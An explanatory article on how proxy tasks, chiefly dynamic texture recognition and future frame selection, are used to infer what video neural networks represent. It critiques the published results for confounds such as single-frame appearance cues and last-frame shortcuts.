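# Proxy tasks as a way to learn what video networks represent: dynamic texture recognition, future frame selection, and their limits

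## What is a proxy task, and why use one to study a video network?

A neural network for video takes in a clip, a short run of frames, and turns it through successive stages of arithmetic into an output, most often a name for the action in the clip. Training sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine this arithmetic, but nobody can tell what the network has learned to detect just by reading them. Researchers therefore give the network a proxy task, a task whose score they treat as evidence of what the network represents rather than as a goal in itself. For instance, telling whether a film is running backwards has little practical use, but a network that can do it has presumably learned something about how events unfold. The approach is still common. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) lists proxy tasks and diagnostic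 benchmarks among the typical methods of existing work on video interpretability.

A video network's accuracy on the task it was built for doesn't show what information it used. That task is usually action recognition, which means assigning a clip to one of a fixed list of actions. *Video Time* (Ghodrati, Gavves and Snoek, 2018) gives the example of "playing basketball", a label that depends mostly on the presence of a basketball court and much less on the order of the frames. A network that labels the clip correctly may have used the players' movements or the court alone, and its accuracy would be the same either way.

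A network can often recognize an action from a still frame alone. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, trained one network on single still frames and another on motion alone. They tested both on UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 videos in 101 action classes. The still-frame network reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with about 1% for guessing. The motion network reached 83.7%, and the two together reached 88.0%. The networks also made different mistakes. The still-frame network confused hammering with head massage, possibly because faces are prominent in both. The motion network confused hammering with brushing teeth, since a hand moves up and down in both.

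Larger models have the same problem. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that a researcher can confirm that V-JEPA 2, a recent video model from Meta, does well on a task without learning which physical concepts the model encodes.

### Static and dynamic information

The basketball example depends on the distinction between static and dynamic information, which *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) made precise. Static information is whatever a single frame provides, such as colour, texture and scene. Dynamic information, such as motion or flicker, can only be obtained from several frames.

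Dynamic information includes more than motion. A stationary flashing light does not move, yet no single frame shows that it is flashing. Dynamic information can also reveal what something looks like. The outline of a camouflaged animal, for example, may be invisible in every frame and appear only when the animal moves. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) concede in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, an extended version of the study, that perceiving an object's motion necessarily reveals its boundary, so no one can completely separate static from dynamic information.

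### Layers, units and optical flow

A network computes in stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a clip are its activations, and the activations of any layer between the input and the output are an intermediate representation. Many video networks are convolutional, meaning that their layers slide small learned filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map of where it responded, called a channel or unit. Kowal and colleagues average each channel over the whole clip, so a layer with 500 channels, for example, produces 500 numbers per clip. These numbers are also called features, and a video encoder is the network, or part of a network, that turns frames into features.

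Some networks receive optical flow, a precomputed estimate of how each pixel moves between two frames, in addition to or instead of the frames themselves. Simonyan and Zisserman write d(u, v) for the displacement vector that moves the point (u, v) in one frame to the corresponding point in the next. Across the frame, the horizontal and vertical components of these vectors each form something like a grey-scale image, so ten successive flow fields make a stack of twenty images that a network can process like any others.

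Optical flow estimates depend on assumptions, chiefly that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and that neighbouring points move alike. In *A New Large Scale Dynamic Texture Dataset with Application to ConvNet Understanding*, Hadji and Wildes point out that windblown leaves, turbulent water and glints of light violate these assumptions. Optical flow therefore captures only some of what counts as dynamic.

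### The networks

The evidence about proxy tasks concerns half a dozen kinds of network, which differ mainly in where they combine one frame with another.

A recurrent network processes frames in order and carries a memory from one to the next. In *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014), an image network first turns each frame into a list of numbers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) then updates its memory c at each frame t by the rule c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t). The term g(t) is new content computed from the current frame and the previous state. The learned gates f(t) and i(t), with values between 0 and 1, set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add.

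*Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) describes C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at once and has no running memory. Its filters span three pixels by three pixels by three frames. Applied to a stack of frames, a three-dimensional filter returns another stack, which keeps the time dimension, while an ordinary two-dimensional filter returns a single image and loses that dimension after one layer.

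Simonyan and Zisserman's original two-stream network processes a still frame in one stream and a stack of optical flow in the other, then combines their predictions at the end. SlowFast, introduced by Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018), also has two branches but computes no optical flow. Its slow branch typically takes one frame in sixteen, about two per second of ordinary video. Its fast branch takes eight times as many frames but has an eighth of the channels, and connections at intermediate layers pass its features into the slow branch.

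Video transformers cut a clip into small blocks, typically two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and let all the blocks exchange information. The ones discussed here are self-supervised, meaning that their training task comes from the video itself and needs no human labels. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) hides 90 to 95% of a clip and learns to rebuild the missing pixels. V-JEPA 2 also hides parts of the clip but learns to predict their features instead of their pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) say in *V-JEPA 2* that this lets the model ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact place of each leaf on a tree. Windblown leaves are a common example of a dynamic texture, the kind of pattern used in one of the two best-known proxy tasks. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a successor, V-JEPA 2.1.

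Finally, a video language model joins a visual encoder to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. A small trained module converts the encoder's features into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the combined system answers questions about the clip in text. Assran and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of these systems apply an image encoder to each frame separately, which leaves any comparison between frames to the language model.

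### The datasets

Besides UCF101, three labelled video datasets come up repeatedly. Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training clips, each about ten seconds long, in 400 classes of human action. Something-Something has 174 classes of simple actions with objects, such as "moving something from left to right" and its mirror image, in which the objects look alike but the motion differs. Its second version has about 169,000 training clips. Diving48 contains only dives, some of which differ by a single rotation or flip. Its makers tried to exclude static cues that reveal the class, but Kowal and colleagues dispute that they succeeded.

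A comparison by Assran and colleagues shows how much the choice of dataset matters. They froze V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images, and trained the same kind of classifier on the features of each. On Kinetics-400, DINOv2 scored 83.6% and the one-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 scored 86.6%. On Something-Something, DINOv2 scored 50.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%. The two encoders had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from video. The 50.7% may also partly reflect changes between frames, because the classifier received the features of all the frames together and could in principle compare them. Still, an encoder trained only on still images scored just three points lower on Kinetics-400, so a high score there is poor evidence that a network follows movement.

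### From a score to a claim about the network

If ordinary benchmarks mix static and dynamic cues, the obvious remedy is a task on which static cues do not help.

1. Choose a property that a network might represent, for example the direction of time.
2. Build a task that seems to require it, such as deciding whether a clip plays forwards or backwards.
3. Train the network on the task, or train a small classifier on the network's features.
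4. Compare the score with chance, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers, and with the scores of other networks.
5. Conclude from a score well above chance that the network represents the property, or from a gap between two networks that one represents it better.

The conclusion depends on the premise, introduced at step 2, that a system without the property would do no better than chance. Nobody measures this; it is a judgement about the task, and it is wrong if the clips contain a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the ability being tested. For example, Simonyan and Zisserman's still-frame network never received two frames together, yet it scored 73% on action recognition in UCF101, where chance is 1%. Anyone who treated action recognition as a proxy task for motion, and compared the result only with chance, would have to conclude that this network represents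 motion.

A low score is even harder to interpret. The network may lack the property, or it may hold the information in a form that the training at step 3 did not extract. A gap between two networks' scores is evidence about their designs only if little else differs. In their test of the direction of time, Ghodrati and colleagues gave every network the same 16 frames. But their C3D had already been trained on sports videos, and the image network beneath their LSTM on still photographs, so the two differed in prior training as well as design.

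### Three ways to train

Step 3 hides a choice that affects what the score means. Researchers follow one of three protocols.

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the task's own data. Hadji and Wildes trained the trainable networks in their main comparison on dynamic textures this way, so that earlier training on other datasets would not affect the results. The score then reflects what a network design can learn from that data, but gives no information about any network that existed before the experiment.

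Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on something else and continues adjusting its weights on the new task. Ghodrati and colleagues fine-tuned C3D. The result reflects both what the network had learned before and what it learned during fine-tuning.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a class or a quantity from the features of a frozen network, one whose weights stay unchanged. Probing comes closest to examining a network as it is. Joseph and colleagues mostly use linear probes, which only weigh and add up the features, because they reason that such a simple model reads out what is already available instead of computing it. Assran and colleagues use a larger probe of four transformer blocks, which can compute more of the answer itself.

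Simonyan and Zisserman ran all three protocols on their still-frame network, using a standard split of UCF101 into training and test videos. They also varied the dropout ratio, the share of units switched off at random during training to discourage memorising.

| Protocol | Accuracy, dropout 0.5 | Accuracy, dropout 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.5% | 52.3% |
| Pretrained on still images, then fine-tuned | 70.8% | 72.8% |
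| Pretrained on still images, frozen, last layer trained | 72.7% | 59.9% |

The design is the same in every row, but the best score ranges from 52.3% to 72.8%. Fine-tuning gained almost nothing over training the last layer alone, so the frozen features already contained nearly everything useful. Yet the frozen result fell by almost 13 points when only the dropout was raised, and a researcher who had tried only the higher dropout would have judged those features much less useful.

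Tong and colleagues report a wider gap. Their transformer reached 32.6% on Something-Something when trained from scratch, and 69.6% when it first learned to rebuild hidden parts of videos and was then fine-tuned. On Kinetics-400, the figures were 68.8% and 80.0%. The from-scratch score on Something-Something alone would make the design look poor at telling the actions apart.

In 2022, Kowal and colleagues criticized proxy tasks on two grounds, using dynamic texture recognition and future frame selection (picking the true later frame of a video from several candidates) as examples. They argued that such tasks do not show what a network has learned in its intermediate layers, and that some of them, dynamic texture recognition in particular, require training on a specific dataset, which prevents researchers from studying the effect of the training data.

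## What did dynamic texture recognition show about video networks?

In dynamic texture recognition, a network has to name the kind of moving pattern that fills a clip. The usual example is a tree in the wind, whose leaves all flutter in much the same way, so "windblown foliage" describes them all. Hadji and Wildes count any clip as a dynamic texture if its movement has the same overall properties across the picture. This includes fire, boiling water, and a motorway on which all the cars move steadily in one direction.

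Dynamic texture recognition is attractive as a proxy task because, if the classes differ only in how things move, a network must detect movement to tell them apart. In most datasets before 2018, however, the classes also differed in many other ways.

### The earlier datasets

Researchers mostly used two datasets, UCLA and DynTex. UCLA has 50 classes with four clips each, and every clip is 75 frames of 48 by 48 pixels, according to *Minimum distance classification for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026). DynTex has several versions, and *Dynamic texture recognition using time-causal and time-recursive spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2017) lists their classes. The smallest version has three classes (sea, grass and trees), and a larger one separates "trees without foliage" from "dense foliage". A photograph is enough to make any of these distinctions, so a high score on DynTex is no evidence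 that a network uses movement. In *A Spatiotemporal Oriented Energy Network for Dynamic Texture Recognition*, Hadji and Wildes (2017) classified every clip in the three-class version correctly by giving each one the label of its nearest neighbour, using features from a pretrained C3D.

The clips within a class were also too alike. Derpanis and Wildes (2012), in *Spacetime Texture Representation and Recognition Based on a Spatiotemporal Orientation Analysis*, report that a popular family of methods recognised about 90% of patterns when all the samples came from the same viewpoint. When a comparative study then tested these methods on non-overlapping views of the same scene, the rate fell to about 20%. Derpanis and Wildes attribute the drop to the methods' dependence on appearance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the recognition rate fell just as far for variants that used only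 the dynamic part of the model. Whatever the cause, the methods had learned particular views more than kinds of movement.

The exception was YUVL, the dataset Derpanis and Wildes introduced, which groups clips by their motion. Its 610 clips are too few to train a large network.

### Classes defined by movement

Hadji and Wildes's Dynamic Texture DataBase (2018) has 10,020 videos, about sixteen times as many as YUVL, divided into 18 classes of movement. The classes are based on spacetime orientation, an idea Derpanis and Wildes had worked out for YUVL.

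Stacking the frames of a clip in order produces a block whose dimensions are width, height and time. A point that stays still traces a line straight along the time axis. A point that moves *a* pixels across and *b* pixels down per frame traces a line in the direction (*a*, *b*, 1), which slants more the faster the point moves. Movement in the clip therefore corresponds to a direction in the block.

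Patterns differ in how many such directions they contain. A passing train has one. A moving background behind a chain-link fence has two, one for the background and one for the fence. Windblown leaves have many jumbled directions, and television noise has none that stands out. In other patterns, nobody can determine the direction. The stripes on a barber pole look the same whether they slide upwards or sideways, and a blinking light changes without moving. This gives five broad groups, which Hadji and Wildes subdivided by how widely the movement varies around each group's defining directions.

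| Spacetime orientation | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | aperture problem, blinking, flicker | barber pole, lightning, fire |
| One dominant | single rigid object, multiple rigid objects, smooth non-rigid, turbulent non-rigid, pluming non-rigid | train, smooth traffic, tap water, geyser, avalanche |
| Several dominant | rotary from the top, rotary from the side, transparency, pluming, explosion, chaotic | fan, tornado, chain-link fence, smoke, fireworks, swarming insects |
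| Heterogeneous | waves, turbulence, stochastic | waving flags, boiling liquid, windblown leaves |
| Isotropic | scintillation | television noise, scintillating water |

### Two labels for the same video

To fill the classes, Hadji and Wildes listed scenes, objects and natural phenomena that might show each kind of movement, then searched three video sites for these names in English, Russian, French, German and Mandarin. They hired and trained two annotators with a background in computer vision, who reviewed every video separately. They considered crowd workers unsuitable because labelling movement while ignoring appearance takes specialist knowledge. When the two annotators disagreed, a third tried to resolve the disagreement, and if that failed, they discarded the video. The annotators also cropped the videos so that the pattern filled at least 90% of the frame.

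The dataset is distinctive because each annotator also gave a video a second label, for what it looks like. A video of cars moving smoothly along a motorway and one of cars crossing a junction in all directions share the appearance label "car traffic", but the first has the dynamics label "multiple rigid objects" and the second has "chaotic". Hadji and Wildes also collected both smooth and chaotic videos of crowds, animal herds and schools of fish.

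The appearance labels form 45 classes. Appearance classes with fewer than 100 videos were dropped, which left 9,206 of the 10,020 videos with both labels. Aeroplane videos, for example, were included in "single rigid object" but were too few to form an appearance class.

### Why optical flow fails on fire and glittering water

Three of the networks compared were already familiar: C3D and the two streams of Simonyan and Zisserman's two-stream network, one for still colour frames (the RGB stream) and one for optical flow. Hadji and Wildes suspected that optical flow was the wrong input for dynamic textures.

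A flow algorithm can only match points that keep their brightness and move with their neighbours. In a fire, a bright patch may be gone by the next frame, leaving nothing to match. On glittering water, one glint disappears and another appears elsewhere as the surface tilts, though nothing has moved between the two places. The algorithm still returns a displacement for every pixel. Transparency causes a different problem, because two movements occur at the same point and the algorithm can give only one displacement there.

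As a replacement they used a measurement from Derpanis and Wildes, appearance-marginalised spatiotemporal oriented energy, or MSOE. It takes three steps.

1. Slide a small three-dimensional filter through the block of frames. The filter responds where brightness varies along its own direction θ. Square the responses and add them up to get an energy, E(θ) = Σ (G(θ) ∗ I)², where I is the brightness of the video, G(θ) is the filter and ∗ stands for the sliding.
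2. Remove the appearance. Upright stripes and diagonal stripes that drift to the right at the same speed excite different filters, so E(θ) still depends on what the pattern looks like. For each movement n, therefore, add the energies of four filters which between them cover every stripe direction compatible with that movement: Ẽ(n) = E(θ₀) + E(θ₁) + E(θ₂) + E(θ₃).
3. Divide by the total for all movements, Ê(n) = Ẽ(n) / (Σ Ẽ(nⱼ) + ε), so that a picture with strong contrast doesn't come out as having more movement. The small constant ε stops noise from dominating where there is hardly any contrast.

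The remaining values give the relative amount of each movement, with the direction of the stripes averaged out. The procedure does not require a point to persist from one frame to the next. In a fireworks clip that Hadji and Wildes use as an illustration, the MSOE channels capture movement in many directions that optical flow misses.

The MSOE stream differs from the flow stream only in its input. The MSOE-two-stream network combines the MSOE and RGB streams by training a simple classifier on their scores.

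### SOE-Net, a network without learned filters

Hadji and Wildes had introduced the last competitor, SOE-Net, the year before. Its filters are all calculated in advance rather than learned, so only the final classifier is trained on labelled examples. The network applies ten three-dimensional filters that point in different directions, squares and normalises their responses, blurs and shrinks the result, and then passes it through the same ten filters again.

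One of their artificial examples shows why repeating the filtering matters. In one clip, a striped pattern moves to the right, stops, then does both again. In the other, a striped pattern moves continuously to the right behind a picket fence with the same stripes. After one round of filtering, the totals are identical because the two clips contain the same amounts of rightward movement and stillness. The second round filters the map of rightward movement that the first produced. In the stop-and-go clip, that map switches on and off over time, so the flicker filter responds. In the fence clip, the map stays constant, so the stillness filter responds.

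SOE-Net keeps appearance information, which MSOE discards. Some of SOE-Net's filters respond to static texture within a frame, so it can use both appearance and dynamics.

### The results

Hadji and Wildes trained all the learned networks from scratch, on a random 70% of the videos in each class, and tested them on the rest. They trained and tested separately for each set of labels. The 2018 table lacks a score for the RGB and flow streams combined, so the score included here comes from Hadji (2019), *Analytically Defined Spatiotemporal ConvNets for Spacetime Image Understanding*.

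| Network | Dynamics, 18 classes | Appearance, 45 classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 74.9% | 75.5% | −0.6 |
| RGB stream | 76.4% | 76.1% | +0.3 |
| Flow stream | 72.6% | 64.8% | +7.8 |
| MSOE stream | 80.1% | 72.2% | +7.9 |
| RGB and flow together | 81.5% | 77.9% | +3.6 |
| MSOE-two-stream | 84.0% | 80.0% | +4.0 |
| SOE-Net | 86.8% | 79.0% | +7.8 |

Hadji and Wildes were struck that the RGB stream beat both C3D and the flow stream on the dynamics labels, even though the other two are designed to capture motion. To find out why, they examined the confusion matrices, which count how often a network mistakes one class for another. The two most confused classes were "chaotic" and "multiple rigid objects", which they had deliberately filled with the same cars, crowds, herds and fish. C3D and the flow stream also did badly on scintillation and transparency, which are hard to recognize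 from a single frame, so a motion network should have an advantage.

They interpreted C3D's results least favourably, concluding that it recognises videos mainly by appearance and is weak at capturing dynamics, possibly because its filters span only three frames. C3D scored about the same on both sets of labels, and on the appearance labels its mistakes resembled those of the RGB stream.

The flow and MSOE streams instead each lost nearly eight points on the appearance labels, where they confused flowers, foliage and bare trees, which sway similarly. On the dynamics labels, the MSOE stream remained accurate in classes that violate the assumptions of optical flow, such as turbulence, transparency and scintillation. Hadji and Wildes concluded that separate streams disentangle motion from appearance better than a single network does, and that flow shouldn't be the default input for motion. SOE-Net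 ranked first on the dynamics labels, which they took as a sign that learned networks could still learn more from the dataset.

### How much does a single frame give away?

All of this assumes that the dynamics labels test dynamics, and the RGB stream's score is a reason to doubt that. Hadji explains that at test time this network scores each frame separately and averages the scores over the video, so the order of the frames makes no difference. Yet it classified the movement correctly in 76.4% of the videos. Guessing among the 18 classes would give about 5.6%, and always choosing the largest class would give slightly more.

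The way the dataset was collected suggests an explanation. Hadji counts 58 search terms for the 18 dynamics classes, or about three per class. A network that recognises fireworks can therefore answer "explosion", and one that recognises a barber pole can answer "aperture problem", without any information about movement. This fails only when the same subject appears in several classes. Even then a still image may help, since a photograph of a junction with cars pointing in all directions suggests chaotic traffic.

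Single frames were also informative in the smaller YUVL dataset, but movement added more. When Hadji and Wildes gave single frames to a two-dimensional version of SOE-Net, it reached 64.0% on the five movement classes, against 95.6% for the full version. That gap is more than 30 points, while on the Dynamic Texture DataBase the best network is only 10.4 points ahead of the RGB stream. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, since the RGB stream had learned its filters from about 7,000 videos and the two-dimensional SOE-Net had no learned filters. This may partly explain why the gap is smaller on the Dynamic Texture DataBase, because a large training set gives a network more opportunity to learn which subjects go with which movements.

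Motion also predicts appearance. The flow stream receives no colour or texture, yet it correctly classified 64.8% of the videos into 45 appearance classes, where guessing gives about 2%. Presumably many things move in distinctive ways, and a flow field also shows the outline of whatever moves.

A sensible baseline for the dynamics labels is therefore 76.4%. C3D's 74.9% is below that, so it provides no evidence that C3D represents movement. With a baseline of 5.6%, the same score would have looked like excellent evidence. C3D could still represent movement, because it might classify some videos correctly by their movement and misclassify others that the RGB stream gets right by their appearance, which would give the same total.

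### What the two labellings still establish

Comparing the two columns is safer than relying on either alone, but we can still conclude little from a single row. The appearance task has 45 classes and the dynamics task has 18, and the appearance set lacks about 800 of the videos, so we don't know what a network with no preference for either would score on each. The RGB stream's near-identical results, 76.4% and 76.1%, therefore don't mean that it handles dynamics and appearance equally well.

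Comparing two networks on both sets of labels is more informative, because any difference in difficulty affects both networks. The MSOE stream is 3.7 points more accurate than the RGB stream on the dynamics labels and 3.9 points less accurate on the appearance labels. With about 3,000 test videos, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so luck in the choice of test videos is unlikely to explain both gaps. A difference in difficulty between the tasks would not reverse the order of the streams either. The study's firmest result is therefore that the MSOE stream has information about movement that the RGB stream lacks, and that the reverse holds for appearance.

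The combined networks indicate that the flow stream, though the weakest on its own, contributes some information about movement. Adding flow to the RGB stream gains 5.1 points on the dynamics labels and 1.8 on the appearance labels. Adding MSOE gains 7.6 and 3.9. Combining any two networks that make different mistakes tends to help a little, but that alone would not obviously produce a larger gain on the dynamics labels.

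Other conclusions come out weaker.

The RGB stream beats C3D by only 1.5 points, too little to rank them with any confidence. But when trained in this way on this amount of data, C3D shows no advantage on the dynamics labels. It makes mistakes similar to those of the RGB stream, which makes it plausible that C3D relies on appearance. The filter-size explanation is a guess, since Hadji and Wildes did not train a C3D with longer filters to test it.

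The claim that two-stream networks are better at disentangling motion from appearance should be reworded, because people separated the two when they chose the inputs. A stream that receives only optical flow cannot learn colour, however it is trained, so its poor appearance score reflects the limits of optical flow more than what two-stream networks learn.

The MSOE stream outperforms the optical flow stream, but the overall scores don't show that it does so by capturing dynamics better. It leads by 7.5 points on the dynamics labels and by 7.4 on the appearance labels. An advantage specific to movement should have been larger on the dynamics labels, unless the correlation between the two sets of labels evened it out. The MSOE stream also receives more input, with 200 images for every ten frames compared with 20 for flow, according to Hadji. The class-by-class confusions and the known assumptions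 of optical flow algorithms do make a strong case against flow on fire and water.

SOE-Net's top score on the dynamics labels makes it awkward to use this task to interpret networks, because SOE-Net was the only system whose filters were designed by hand and so didn't need interpreting. Its score also fell 7.8 points between the two columns, exactly as much as the flow stream's, even though SOE-Net keeps static texture and the flow stream does not. The size of the drop therefore doesn't indicate whether a network has appearance information.

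The dataset allowed a stricter test, in which a network would see only the car traffic videos and have to classify the traffic as smooth or chaotic. Recognising cars would no longer help. Single frames might still contain clues, but the RGB stream's accuracy would show how much these help. Hadji and Wildes built the material for this test and used it to explain the confusions, but their headline scores average over all 18 classes, and in most of them the subject of a video is a good guide to its class.

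### Since 2018

These scores are for designs from 2014 to 2018. There seem to be no published results on the Dynamic Texture DataBase for the video networks of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown how well a network such as V-JEPA 2 would do. Recent work on dynamic textures still uses older datasets such as UCLA and DynTex, which Hadji and Wildes had already called saturated in 2018. In *LP2DH*, Ding, Ren and colleagues (2026) report 99.80% on UCLA and 98.52% on a version of DynTex, using a method that turns small differences in brightness into short binary codes. *Minimum distance classification for nonlinear dynamical systems* reaches 86% on UCLA.

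Testing a current video model on the larger dataset would require a current still-image encoder as a baseline. The RGB stream was trained only on the dataset's own frames. An encoder trained on a vast number of photographs would probably identify the movements from single frames more than 76.4% of the time, which would leave a smaller margin for a video model to show that it uses motion.

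## What did future frame selection and its companion tasks show?

Dynamic texture recognition tests whether a network can tell one kind of movement from another. In 2018 Ghodrati and colleagues studied the broader question of how well a network handles time. They devised three tasks that they considered more direct than "proxy tasks like activity recognition", where a network can recognize basketball from the court instead of the movement. Their tasks are still proxy tasks, since the scores matter only as evidence about the network.

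### Three properties of time

Each task corresponds to a property of time. The first is asymmetry, which means that most events look different when played backwards. In the corresponding task, called arrow of time, a network decides whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards.

The second is continuity, meaning that what happens next follows smoothly from what came before, at least over a short span. In future frame selection, the network sees the beginning of a video and picks the true later frame from several candidates.

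To test causality, Ghodrati and colleagues used the action labels of the Something-Something dataset. "Putting something into something" and "pretending to put something into something" involve the same hands and objects and differ only in what happens.

Future frame selection is easier to score than frame generation, the more obvious test of continuity, because each answer is either right or wrong. A diver on a board has many possible futures, so a generated frame can be reasonable and still differ from the recording. Producing realistic pixels is also a difficult skill in itself, and a blurry picture doesn't necessarily mean a bad forecast. Scoring a model by its own prediction error works only for models that make predictions. Ghodrati and colleagues concede that selection has no practical use, since nobody making a real forecast already has the future frame.

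### How the selection task works

1. Keep 24 of the 101 classes in UCF101, those in which time has a visible direction. This leaves out static actions such as playing the flute and periodic ones such as hula hoop, where a future frame looks much like a past one.
2. Show the network a video up to a cut-off point τ. There are twelve cut-offs, from the 5th frame to the 100th, or 0.4 to 8.3 seconds at 12 frames per second.
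3. Take the last frame of the video as the true future, and draw the wrong candidates at random from the first 80% of the same video.
4. In training, present one candidate at a time and have the network answer whether it is the true future frame.
5. In testing, have the network choose among all the candidates, and average the accuracy over the cut-offs.

Ghodrati and colleagues state that there are five options at test time but list chance as 25%, the rate for four options, instead of 20%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the networks, and all three score more than 20 points above either figure.

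The baseline rule compares the last observed frame with each candidate, using features from an image network, and chooses the most similar one. It involves no learning about time.

### The three encoders

Ghodrati and colleagues compared the LSTM and C3D with their own design, the Time-Aligned DenseNet. The three models differ mainly in how they use their weights over time.

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. In the simplest form, its state is h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), where x(t) is the current frame, h(t−1) is the previous state and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The LSTM adds gates, but it also uses one set of weights from the start of a clip to the end. C3D slides its filters over short runs of frames and stacks several layers, so later layers cover longer stretches.

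The Time-Aligned DenseNet has a separate layer for each frame, which computes h(t) = f(x(t), h(1), …, h(t−1); θ(t)). Each layer has its own weights θ(t) and receives the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas the LSTM keeps only a running summary of earlier frames. Each layer adds 12 feature maps, so 16 frames produce 192.

### The results

| | Arrow of time, UCF101 | Arrow of time, Pickup videos | Future frame selection | Something-Something |
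|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 67.5% | 80.0% | 46.9% | 15.7% |
| C3D | 57.1% | 57.1% | 51.9% | 28.2% |
| Time-Aligned DenseNet | 79.4% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 30.4% |
| Comparison method | none | 80.6% (hand-made features) | 24.2% (frame similarity) | 16.0% (Temporal Segment Network) |
| Chance, as listed | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.5% |

The Pickup videos are 180 YouTube clips, 155 running forwards and 25 backwards. Always answering "forwards" would score 86%, more than any result in the table, so the listed chance rate of 50% only makes sense if each clip appeared in both directions, as in the UCF101 version. With so few clips, the standard error at 80% accuracy is about three points, so the LSTM, the Time-Aligned DenseNet and the hand-made features are effectively tied.

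On UCF101, accuracy varied greatly between classes. Billiards and cliff diving were easy for all three networks, while the LSTM and C3D did worse than chance on punching, drumming and military parades. The LSTM scored below 75% on 79 of the 101 classes, C3D on 86 and the Time-Aligned DenseNet on 39. The averages partly reflect how many classes have a visible direction in time. Footage may also contain artificial cues to direction, such as compression traces.

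All these scores are now out of date. In 2025, a classifier trained on the frozen features of the best V-JEPA 2 model reached 77.3% on the second version of Something-Something. The 2018 comparison is still useful for what it shows about this kind of test.

### Why did the LSTM beat C3D on one task and lose on the others?

Ghodrati and colleagues explain the arrow-of-time result by what each design can learn. An LSTM learns transitions, or how each state depends on earlier ones. C3D uses convolution, which they equate with learning correlations between frames, and they argue that correlations miss this dependence on order.

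They attribute the future frame selection results to the spatial side of the task. C3D's filters cover space and time together and can specialise in recognising the most similar future frame. On Something-Something, they blame the LSTM's shared weights, which they consider too rigid for such varied sequences.

The first explanation is weak because convolution can detect the order of frames. A filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 on three successive frames gives a positive response where a point brightens and a negative one where it darkens, and playing the clip backwards swaps the two. C3D could therefore have learned the direction of time, and its low score may have more to do with training. Ghodrati and colleagues gave it a learning rate ten times lower than the others because its training was unstable at higher rates. C3D had also learned from consecutive frames, but here it received 16 frames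 taken from across the whole video.

The explanation based on shared weights has a different problem because the networks didn't receive the same input. The LSTM took its features from a late, fully connected layer of an image network, where the layout of the picture is no longer explicit. On Something-Something, these features were averages over the whole picture. The Time-Aligned DenseNet took feature maps from a convolutional layer, which preserve the layout. Losing spatial information would hurt performance on exactly the two tasks where the LSTM did worse, whether or not it shared its weights. Testing an LSTM on feature maps, or a Time-Aligned DenseNet with shared weights, would have distinguished the two explanations.

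Differences in size and number of input frames also complicate the comparison between the networks, which had earlier been trained on different material. For the tasks on UCF101, the LSTM had 143 million parameters, C3D had 78 million and the Time-Aligned DenseNet had 69 million. On Something-Something, C3D received 16 frames and the others received four.

Ghodrati and colleagues also conclude that sharing weights can be worse than not modelling order at all. They base this on the Temporal Segment Network, which averages over the parts of a video and so discards their order. It beat the LSTM by 0.3 points on 11,522 validation clips, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The comparison does suggest that this LSTM gained nothing from the order of its four frames.

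Still, the LSTM and C3D should not have changed places if each network had a single level of temporal ability and the tasks measured only that. Either the tasks measure different abilities, or they also measure other things, such as how well a network preserves spatial layout. In both cases, one score can't show that a network is better at modelling time. The Time-Aligned DenseNet did best on every task, but with these differences in input and training, its lead doesn't show which part of the design was responsible.

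### What singles out the last frame?

In the selection task, the right answer is always the last frame of a video, and no wrong answer comes from the last fifth. During training, a network could therefore choose correctly by recognizing the end of a clip, without the grasp of continuity that the task is supposed to reward.

A network could select the correct future frame by learning what the end of a clip usually looks like. If clips of diving tend to finish with a splash, a candidate that shows a splash is probably correct, whatever the observed frames contain. Choosing classes with a visible direction of time makes this easier, because in those classes the end looks different from the beginning.

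The cut-offs create another possible shortcut. A ten-second clip has 120 frames at this rate, so the wrong candidates come from the first 96. If the network has processed everything up to frame 100, the correct candidate is the only new frame, and memory is enough to identify it. If the cut-off is frame 5, nearly all the candidates come later and the correct one is the furthest away, so the frame that continues the clip most smoothly is a wrong answer.

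This also explains why the frame similarity baseline does so badly. The candidate that looks most like the current frame usually comes from nearby in the video, and at most cut-offs that is not the last frame. The baseline's score of 24.2% shows that picking the most similar frame works poorly, but it doesn't rule out that a network could pick the right one by recognising endings or remembering what has already appeared.

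Ghodrati and colleagues did not report the simple control of hiding the observed frames and showing the networks only the candidates. If the networks had still scored around 50%, the task would have been testing what endings look like. Without that control, nobody knows how much the networks' scores of 46.9 to 56.3% depend on the observed frames.

### Choosing the future in 2026

*EgoExo-Next* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent relative of the 2018 task, deals directly with the problem of the last frame. It contains 2,503 questions, each with four pictures as possible answers, taken from first-person video and from video of the same activities filmed from outside. In three of the four subtasks, a model is given a sequence of frames and must choose the picture that comes next. The candidates come from the same action and include earlier moments and moments that are too late.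 A quarter of the questions have one future candidate, a quarter have two, and so on up to four.

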